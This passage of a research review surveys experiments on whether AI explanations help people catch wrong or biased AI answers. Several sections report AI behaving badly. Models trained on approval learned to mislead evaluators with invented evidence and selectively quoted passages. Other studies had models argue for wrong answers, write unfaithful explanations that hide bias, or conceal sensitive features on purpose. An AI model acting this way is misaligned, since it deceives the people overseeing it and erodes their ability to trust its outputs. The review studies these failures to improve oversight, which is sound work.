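People who know the subject may be less impressed by length than these participants, who had little knowledge with which to judge the AI's answers. When participants changed the AI's answer to an exam question, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the AI's original answer was right 39% of the time.

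### Training on human approval

If people accept some wrong answers because they sound right, training a model to give answers people approve of could make its errors more convincing. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Being correct is one way to score well, but a model that can't work out the correct answer can still raise its score by sounding more convincing.

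In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained another, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each of the first model's answers. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test inputs.

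Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted, which Wen and colleagues call the false-positive rate, is a measure of overreliance. On the reading task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from general user preferences. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often.

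The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. It also selected real fragments of the passage that supported the wrong answer. A reader who checks such a fragment will find it in the passage, just as a reviewer who checks the largest customer's payments will find that it did pay through September.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and objected to the training setup. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before they reached the model. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened passages. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score only how good an argument sounded. A model trained this way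 has little chance to learn to answer correctly, and Chandna and colleagues argue that the setup is unlike normal RLHF.

Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training result for the general reward model, then supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason step by step. In the new setup, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original setup it had stayed near chance. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper doesn't mention cutting the passages.

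The failed replication is also limited, because it covers only one of the three training setups and didn't include a new human study. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text alone can't explain the original result. The critique casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces such misleading models, but people did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

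The programming result has a separate weakness. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and the training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, without using human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because the students mostly checked programs with simple tests. Its scores did correlate with the students' judgments (0.59), almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63).

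### Separating fluency from everything else

None of these experiments varied fluency alone. Kim and colleagues came closest to isolating expressed confidence, because they changed only the opening words. Steyvers and colleagues told the models how sure to sound, which also changed the reasons the models gave. For example, one exam question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The short, unsure version gave the right answer, velocity, but the reason it gave for doubt was that the carts might have different velocities before and after the collision. A reader might trust that answer less because of the muddled reasoning, even if the words "I am not sure" had no effect on her. Only the nine-word versions avoid this problem.

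Length is hard to separate from content because longer explanations usually contain more reasons. One solution is to add uninformative text. Lukassen and colleagues used this control in experiments on forecasts of a household's electricity use, and concluded that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. However, the judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result is only a hypothesis about human readers.

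In Wen and colleagues' study, the model's programs became less readable as people accepted more of the wrong ones. After training, the incorrect programs had more complex structure and fewer helper functions, the named blocks that break code into steps. One of them passed every test that a student reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's incorrect program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and the student could easily locate its error.

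The less readable programs didn't make the students better judges, contrary to what we would expect if difficult text prompts analytic thinking, as Alter et al. proposed. The students worked slightly harder on these programs, spending 558 seconds on each instead of 540 and writing a few more tests, but much of that effort went into tests that the wrong programs passed. The result may not apply to prose, because people can't run an explanation of an allowance as they can run code. But it shows that people can accept more errors even when the text is no easier to read.

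A direct test of fluency would compare smooth and clumsy versions of the same explanation, with the same facts, hedges and length, for both right and wrong answers. Researchers have planned a fluency experiment with experts. Until such results exist, the case that smooth AI prose by itself leads to overreliance depends mostly on studies of short statements.

### Whether the results apply to 2026 systems

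Most of the models in these experiments are old by 2026 standards, including GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and the 2023 version of Copilot. Rathi and colleagues' formula helps to separate how often models give confident wrong answers from how much people rely on confident wording, and both may have changed. Better models should give fewer confident wrong answers, as the gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B suggests. But people may rely more on confident wording once they learn that a system is usually right.

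Suppose that only 2% of a new system's confident answers are wrong, and people rely on 90% of all its confident answers. The overreliance risk is then 1.8%, less than a quarter of GPT-4o's in English. But if people rely on right and wrong answers equally, as the formula assumes, they still accept 90% of the wrong ones.

Newer systems may also be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

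In the first experiment, the AI shifted opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did. It also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment on real charity donations, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

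The AI's advantage depended on the length and speed of its replies. It averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached fell from 4.1 points to zero.

This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer text makes readers more confident, but it can't show that length alone was responsible. The limit also slowed the AI down and left it less room for facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it could supply quickly. More information from a person didn't clearly have the same effect. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, about 1.6 more, but didn't become significantly more persuasive.

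These experiments measured changes of opinion on policies that have no agreed right answer, so they can't show whether people accepted more errors. A reviewer also has a different task, since she has to check an explanation and may have a file to check it against. But an explanation with six times as many words probably gives her more claims to check, which increases the effort of checking, a factor in the model that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested.

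The experts in this research were the persuaders, so it doesn't show how easily an AI can persuade an expert. The nearest evidence is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowing more about a policy may therefore protect people somewhat, but it is very different from having an auditor's training.

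## Experiments that compare explanations with bare AI recommendations

An AI system could also give its answer without reasons. The accountant would then have the $1.2 million figure and the company's file, but no explanation based on past losses or the largest customer's payments. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers give one group the answer with reasons and another group the answer alone. They then compare how often each group follows the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

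Early results were discouraging. According to a summary in Communications of the ACM, a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft found that explanations could make people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Much of the research from those years used explanations that listed rules or influential factors. Language models write prose instead, which might be easier to check or merely more convincing.

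### More agreement, same accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on 320 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Half used facts such as study time and absences to predict whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. The other half used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 68% of the time on the student task and 74% on the income task.

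The experiment had four groups of 80 people. One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation. For the neutral version, the researchers just asked GPT-4o to explain its prediction. They asked for "a persuasive style" in the second version and "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" in the third. Some of the third version's prose was florid, such as its description of a 28-year-old manager as "a shining example of success in modern America". The three versions had similar average lengths, so length is unlikely to explain differences between them.

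Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The explanations appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only when the text was complete.

Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). By a rough calculation, an experiment of this size would usually detect a gap of about five percentage points between two conditions but could miss a smaller one.

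People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations could be due to chance. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive did not raise reliance further, perhaps because people found the propaganda unconvincing. None of the explanations detectably changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

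GPT-4o was no longer a current model when the paper came out. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar differences in style between the three versions, but they did not test the newer texts on people.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation within the same person. Twenty-seven master's students solved RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver chooses the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. They answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a written rationale in one block of puzzles and a heatmap of the image in the other.

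The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Their confidence, on a 1-to-5 scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. In the analysed trials where the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw its explanation. With only 27 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

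*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on real screening decisions at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals for a global health challenge should reach the next round. They worked without AI, with a bare pass-or-fail recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

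*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, is an earlier account of the experiment that describes its design in more detail. The recommendations came from GPT-4. The evaluators were 72 experts (people affiliated with MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers) and 156 screeners from the wider community. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of the three conditions.

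In an experiment by Lane and colleagues, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation. Rationales increased this agreement but did not improve quality over bare recommendations. Lane and colleagues attribute the extra agreement to the rationales' persuasiveness and their consistency across the judging criteria. But consistency is weak evidence when a single model has written the whole rationale, because its assessments of the different criteria are not independent.

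Accounts of the experiment differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI. The 2025 paper reports that people screened better with either kind of AI help than without it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, people given rationales agreed with the AI more than people given bare recommendations, but their decisions were no better.

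A medical experiment may support the same conclusion. DHInsights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions. It reports that the researchers found that adding explanations to an AI's prediction might do more harm than good in some situations.

### Following wrong advice

More reliance should raise accuracy if the AI is usually right. To see why it may not, consider a choice between two options, such as pass or fail, where following a right prediction always gives the right answer and following a wrong one never does. Then

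accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

where a is the share of the AI's predictions that are right, R is the share of right predictions that people follow, and W is the share of wrong predictions that they follow.

Suppose a is 70%, roughly GPT-4o's accuracy in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. If an explanation raises both R and W by 5 points, people gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the right predictions and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones. The net gain of 2 points is too small for an experiment of that size to detect reliably. For people's accuracy to stay the same, W would have to rise more than twice as much as R, for instance by 7 points against 3.

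Marusich and colleagues therefore looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they could partly tell the two apart. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. If both rose by similar amounts, people had mainly become more accepting, like Reviewer B, but if reliance on wrong predictions rose more, they had also become worse at telling right from wrong, like Reviewer C.

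The researchers ran this exploratory analysis to make sense of the main results and had not planned it before the experiment, so it needs to be replicated.

In another exploratory result, about 30% of people scored higher than the AI when given the prediction alone and 31% when given a neutral explanation, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive conditions. This difference could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations, even though timing started only once the text was complete, but the extra time didn't make them more accurate.

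Wright reports that rationales in the screening experiment made evaluators especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, and that this "substantially" increased wrongful rejections of good proposals. Lane and colleagues write more cautiously in the 2025 paper that rationales may increase the rejection of unconventional proposals with high potential.

A rejection counted as wrong if an independent panel of experts thought the proposal should advance. Nobody knew which of the 48 projects would succeed, so an evaluator who disagreed with the panel may sometimes have been right. If the panel shared a preference with the evaluators, the count would also leave out some real mistakes.

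A rise in wrongful rejections also doesn't by itself show that people became worse judges, because they may only have become stricter. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* reports that evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. The distinction may matter less for MIT Solve, since a promising project rejected in the first round is lost whatever the reason.

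In all these experiments, the AI argued for an answer it had chosen itself. Other researchers have deliberately asked models to defend wrong answers. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that these explanations made wrong answers look right to people and to language models acting as judges. The models often reframed the question or picked out details that favoured the wrong answer. The sentence about the customer who paid on time through September is an example of such a detail.

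However, the human and AI judges hardly agreed on individual explanations. The correlation between their scores was never above 0.1, so an AI judge would be a poor substitute for people in such a test.

In a 2025 experiment on misinformation, Danry and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs more often after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. Marusich and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that deceptive explanations can also persuade more than no explanation.

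These experiments probably exaggerate the danger of ordinary mistakes, because someone chose the wrong answer and then asked for the best case for it. But a model that explains its own unintentional mistake also has to give reasons for something false, and the reader can't tell the two cases apart.

### A test where explanations helped

The clearest evidence in favour of explanations comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. These questions test verbal logic, for example by asking which statement would weaken a short argument. Eighty science and engineering students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose hard questions, six of which the model had answered correctly and four incorrectly, and randomly assigned 20 students to each condition.

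| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Correct option chosen when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation based on a test-preparation guide | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups, and were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones.

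Cohen and colleagues call the second of these percentages the recovery rate. It is based on only 80 judgments per condition, from 20 students and four wrong AI answers. With ChatGPT-5's explanations, 38 of the 80 judgments were correct, compared with 22 without them. Each question supplies a quarter of the judgments, so one unusually revealing explanation could account for most of the 20-point gap.

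The statistics for recovery are also less reliable than those for accuracy. The paper reports the same test result for both measures (H = 22.30), which suggests a copying error, and it compares individual conditions only on accuracy.

Recovery also measures more than rejecting wrong advice, because a student had to turn down the AI's answer and then pick the correct one of the three remaining options. A student who rejected 80% of the wrong answers and guessed among the remaining options would recover about 27% of the time, almost the same rate as the group with no explanations. That group may therefore have rejected many wrong answers without knowing what to choose instead. The experiment shows that explanations helped students find the correct option, but they may not have helped students notice that the AI was wrong. A reviewer whose job is to flag suspect outputs for someone else mainly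 needs to notice errors.

The explanations were also unusual. The researchers prompted ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on every option, describing the option's content and how it related to the argument. A student whose AI had wrongly chosen option B could still read its comment on option C. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the text gave reasons for one prediction. An explanation of the allowance that covered several options would weigh $1.2 million against, say, $3 million and $6 million, and might well have to mention the largest customer.

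The comments may have helped participants understand the questions as well as reason about them. The study required participants to know enough English to understand the questions but did not formally test this, and a plain restatement of each option would have helped anyone who found the original hard to follow.

The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so we can't tell how many of the four hard questions these students would have answered correctly on their own. In another LSAT experiment, which Marusich and colleagues cite, Bo and colleagues (2025) found that people with a language model's help did slightly worse than the model alone. The benefit Cohen and colleagues found is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment should be repeated with more questions and with explanations that cover only the AI's chosen answer.

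### Whether the reader can verify the answer

Fok and Weld had already proposed a reason for such mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). According to its subtitle, explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", meaning that they seldom help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld suggest that an explanation helps when it lets the reader verify the answer. In the earlier formula for deciding whether to check, such an explanation raises d or lowers c.

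The idea fits the contrast between the LSAT questions and the predictions about students and earners. An LSAT question contains everything the reader needs, so she can test a reason by thinking it through, much as she could reject the claim that losses "will therefore not exceed 3%". But she can't work out by reasoning alone whether a particular student passed. GPT-4o's neutral explanation for one student included the facts that the student had missed only two classes, had never failed a course and drank very little. The reader could already see these facts in the table, so she could confirm that GPT-4o had copied them correctly, but she couldn't tell from them whether the student had passed.

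The proposal screeners applied some objective criteria, such as whether an entry met a factual requirement, and others that called for personal judgment. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* reports no significant difference between rationales and bare recommendations on the objective criteria. On the subjective ones, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. The results were similar for experts and non-experts.

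When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if the AI gave a rationale. Lane and colleagues suggest that the clicks may reflect scepticism or a search for further information. People who already doubted the recommendation might naturally click more, so the rationale may not have prompted the search. Still, we would expect this pattern if written reasons help people who check them but mostly persuade people who can't.

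| Task | What readers could verify | Effect of adding written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Student results and incomes (Marusich and colleagues) | The facts cited, but not the outcome | More reliance, no clear change in accuracy |
| Proposals, objective criteria (Lane and colleagues) | Often the answer itself | No clear change in agreement |
| Proposals, subjective criteria (Lane and colleagues) | Little | More agreement with the AI |
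| LSAT questions (Cohen and colleagues) | The answer, by reasoning | Higher accuracy |
| RAVEN puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | The answer, by comparing shapes | No clear change in accuracy |

In a RAVEN puzzle, every shape is on the screen, and anyone who works out the rule can confirm the missing panel. In a second RAVEN experiment, with 100 students, those with AI help got 53.5% to 60.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 24.6% for those without it. Although answers can be checked this way, adding a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference.

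When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the right panel 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, while those who saw probabilities found it 37.5% of the time. The differences between these rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The groups also solved different puzzles, with predictions from different models, so some groups may have had puzzles that were easier to correct.

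Fok and Weld's hypothesis could still hold if these explanations were verifiable in principle but hard to use. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal rule back into shapes takes extra mental effort. The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues supports this interpretation, since the highlighted and written routes contained the same information but did not work equally well. The hypothesis would then be that explanations help when they make checking easy, which is close to the cost theory.

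But if we decide that an explanation was hard to use only after seeing that it didn't help, no result can count against this version of the hypothesis. On the LSAT, the two kinds of written explanation accompanied the same questions but led to quite different accuracy (72.5% and 55.5%), so the task can't be the only thing that matters. Researchers need to measure how verifiable each explanation is before running the experiment. For example, they could time one group using the explanations to prove answers right or wrong, then use that group's times and success rates to predict how much the explanations help a second group.

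The maze experiment comes closest to such a test because it varied how easily people could check a route but kept the maze the same. The other experiments differ in task, AI model, readers and style of explanation, and any of these differences could have produced the pattern in the table.

If the hypothesis is right, the explanation of the allowance should help reviewers catch a bad inference or a false loss rate, especially if the system displays the source beside the claim. It would not help them notice the missing letter. LSAT questions never pose that problem, because test-takers can safely assume that nothing is missing from the page.

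## Experiments on whether reviewers notice bias

Embedded bias poses the same problem as the missing letter. When a bank's AI system marks down loan applicants of one ethnicity and its explanations mention only income, every income figure may be right, but the explanations leave out ethnicity, the reason the reviewer would most want to know.

Catching such a bias can mean several things. The reviewer may notice it and be able to say which group the system favours. She may correct a decision by approving an applicant whom the system wrongly refused. She may also avoid the same bias in later decisions that she makes without the system. Each can happen without the others. A reviewer who dislikes the system for other reasons might overturn a biased refusal without noticing any bias, and one who notices the bias might let the refusal stand because her employer wants fewer risky loans. Most of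 the experiments below measure only one of these outcomes.

### How an explanation hides a bias

An explanation can hide a bias if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models changed their answers because of features that their written reasoning never mentioned. Ethnicity likewise influences the bank's system without appearing in its explanations.

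Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, ran a related test on newer models. They had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, decide whether online comments that mentioned a racial group were hate speech. To measure bias, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and recorded how much the model's probability for its verdict changed. This change, which they call individual unfairness, averaged about 2.5 percentage points across 4,000 verdicts.

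They then asked the same model whether each verdict relied on bias or stereotypes. It flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and these were less biased than the rest. Swapping the group words moved the flagged verdicts by an average of 0.065 points and the others by 2.59 points.

In another version of the test, the model picked five words from the comment to explain each verdict. In 1,904 cases, none of the five words named a group, yet swapping the comment's group words still moved the verdict by 1.49 points on average. When the model did pick a group word, the swap moved the verdict by 3.55 points on average. The explanations therefore gave some information about bias but left a good deal out.

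GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, was somewhat better at judging Qwen's verdicts. The verdicts it flagged moved by 4.42 points and the rest by 2.35. Wang and colleagues did better than either model with a simple calculation. They ranked the verdicts by how much they depended on group words, using Qwen's internal gradients, which measure how sensitive a verdict is to each word. Unfairness averaged 5.02 points in the top half of the ranking and 0.09 in the bottom half.

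Most of these effects are small, and five words picked from a comment are not a written explanation. The test shows that a model can miss its own bias when asked about it directly, but we can't infer from it how often the prose of a large 2026 system contains a hidden one.

Developers can also hide a bias on purpose. Wang and colleagues cite two papers from 2020, one by Slack and colleagues and one by Pruthi and colleagues, which show that developers can train a model so that sensitive features appear unimportant in its explanations. Anyone who inspects those explanations may then mistake biased predictions for fair ones.

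Even an explanation that reports the system's reasons accurately can hide a bias. Suppose the bank's system never receives an applicant's ethnicity but does use the postcode, and one ethnic group lives mostly in a few postcodes. Ethnicity is a protected feature, meaning that the bank must not use it to treat people differently, and the postcode is a proxy for it. "We refused this loan because of high default rates in the applicant's postcode" would be a faithful explanation, but the reviewer will recognise the bias only if she knows which ethnic group lives there. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes protected features from proxies and classes bias that works through a proxy as indirect.

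Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) argue in *Auditing Biases* that bias in an explanation may sometimes be desirable, and they object to it only when it leads to unfairness. For example, a bank might reasonably explain a loan refusal differently to a first-time borrower than to a company treasurer. They also point out that researchers know less about bias in explanations than about bias in the answers themselves.

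### Biased recommendations in résumé screening

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct biased recommendations when choosing job candidates. They recruited participants in the United States through Prolific and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview.

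Two of the five candidates were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Their names and memberships, such as an office in a Black student union, indicated their race. Wilson and colleagues chose four work histories of similar quality for each job, using ratings from 40 people in a separate study. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Since participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

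Every participant first chose candidates without AI. In the next three scenarios, a simulated AI recommended candidates with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias, in random order. The unbiased version recommended one White candidate and one from the other group. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, averaged over the three racial comparisons.

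| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 49.3% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

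Participants chose each group about equally often when they worked alone, but with AI recommendations they favored whichever group the AI favored. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

We can estimate how often they went along with the AI. Suppose people followed it in a share s of decisions and otherwise chose as they did without it. For severe bias towards White candidates,

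0.904 = s + (1 − s) × 0.493

so s is about 0.81. Severe bias against White candidates gives the same value. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, s is between about 0.67 and 0.74.

People rarely corrected the bias, but the experiment made it easy to follow the AI. They had four minutes to decide between four candidates of similar quality. Letting the AI break the tie is defensible in any single case, but it causes harm when the AI breaks every tie the same way.

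The participants also had little chance to notice a pattern. Each saw only one scenario with moderate bias and one with severe bias, and a fair AI might well prefer the two White candidates for a particular job. Wilson and colleagues had told participants only that they wanted to know whether the AI's recommendations resembled people's and made decisions more efficient. They did not report how many participants noticed the bias. The AI gave no reasons for its recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether a written explanation would have exposed or hidden the bias.

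Participants' ratings of the recommendations provide some indirect evidence. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed decisions by only 4% on average when it matched stereotypes, with White candidates recommended for high-status jobs and the others for low-status ones. When the bias ran the other way, it changed decisions by 49.3% among participants who gave that rating. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist stereotyped bias more easily because it is more obvious. They may be right, but the analysis was exploratory. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding, so those who had ignored the AI had good reason to call it unimportant.

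In some settings, people who notice bias do seem more likely to correct for it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people chose between candidates with help from an AI that favoured either Germans or Turks. Those who noticed the bias relied on the AI less. But the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed it, and those who did may have been more sceptical of the AI from the start.

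### Professionals who knew about the bias

If reviewers fail to correct bias only because they don't notice it, telling them about it should lead them to correct it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports how the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this on people who hire or lend for a living.

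The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal characteristics who would do well at each task.

Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how many sums the chosen applicants had solved or how much of the loan those applicants had repaid. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had help from a "fair" AI, and 477 from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score.

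The researchers told the professionals what each AI did. Those with the generic AI learned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate between applicants. They also saw which characteristics the AI preferred and a grade for every characteristic of every applicant. A man might have two plus signs beside his gender and the woman competing with him two minus signs beside hers, so the explanation showed the bias on the same screen as the recommendation.

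The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, 55% of the time according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. That is close to the 50% expected from random choices and far below the rate among participants in the résumé experiment. The low rate left little room for the warning to reduce it, but with about 5,700 choices in each AI group, the experiment would probably have detected a drop of about three percentage points.

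Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the AI did not reduce the bias by nationality. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, professionals also favoured men, and they favoured Germans over Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. They also conclude that the professionals followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. But people who prefer men will agree with an AI that prefers men even if they ignore it. In the analysis of individual choices, the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one, so the AI apparently added its own influence without strengthening that of their preferences.

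People who knew about the bias may have left it uncorrected partly because of money. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. The generic version was also more accurate than the fair one, at least in the data the researchers used to build both (91.3% versus 84.5% in hiring). But money can't be the whole explanation, because people who cared only about earnings would have followed the AI much more than 55% of the time.

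In later interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment, the professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but these answers suggest that the professionals could have noticed a bias and still thought they had no authority to correct it.

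EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research centre, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discriminatory treatment. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a warning and a visible explanation weren't enough to prevent it when people earned more by following the AI. No group had a rule about when to override the AI, or lost money by treating applicants unfairly. The paper also doesn't report how many professionals took in the warning, so we can't distinguish those who knew about the bias and accepted it from those who clicked past the warning.

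Even the fair AI may have used proxies. The researchers first tried software tools designed to remove bias, but couldn't protect gender and nationality at the same time to their satisfaction, so they withheld both from the model. The model still used income, which would have carried some information about gender if the men in the sample earned more than the women. Because the explanation listed gender as irrelevant, a professional who looked only for the word "gender" would have found nothing wrong.

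It is also unclear what a corrected decision would look like. Wilson and colleagues could use an even split as the standard because their candidates were of similar quality. Real applicants differ, and people disagree about what fair treatment of them requires. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, asks whether a reviewer at a company that uses a hiring system would have to follow the fairness standard of the company that built it. It argues that without a settled standard, it is hard to prove that automation bias affected a reviewer's decision.

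### Judging bias from an explanation

Neither experiment measured how accurately people can judge bias from an explanation. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this in a small study with six annotators and 48 of the online comments about race. An annotator read a comment, judged whether it was toxic and then saw three explanations of the AI's verdict. The explanations contained no prose and marked how much each word had contributed to the verdict, as calculated by different methods. For each explanation, the annotator rated from 1 to 5 how far the verdict seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes.

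Wang and colleagues then correlated these ratings with each verdict's individual unfairness, which they measured by swapping the group words as before. A correlation of 1 would mean that perceived bias rose exactly in step with measured bias, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Explanation method | Shows the direction of each word's influence | Correlation with measured unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
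|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | No | 0.433 | 2.920 |
| Attention | No | 0.402 | 2.256 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.342 | 2.780 |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | 0.254 | 2.518 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | No | 0.123 | 3.179 |
| Input × gradient, mean | Yes | −0.078 | 2.439 |

The annotators' ratings correlated most strongly with measured bias, at 0.433, when the explanations came from occlusion, which removes each word in turn and records how the model's prediction changes. Even then, the ratings accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in measured bias (0.433² = 0.19).

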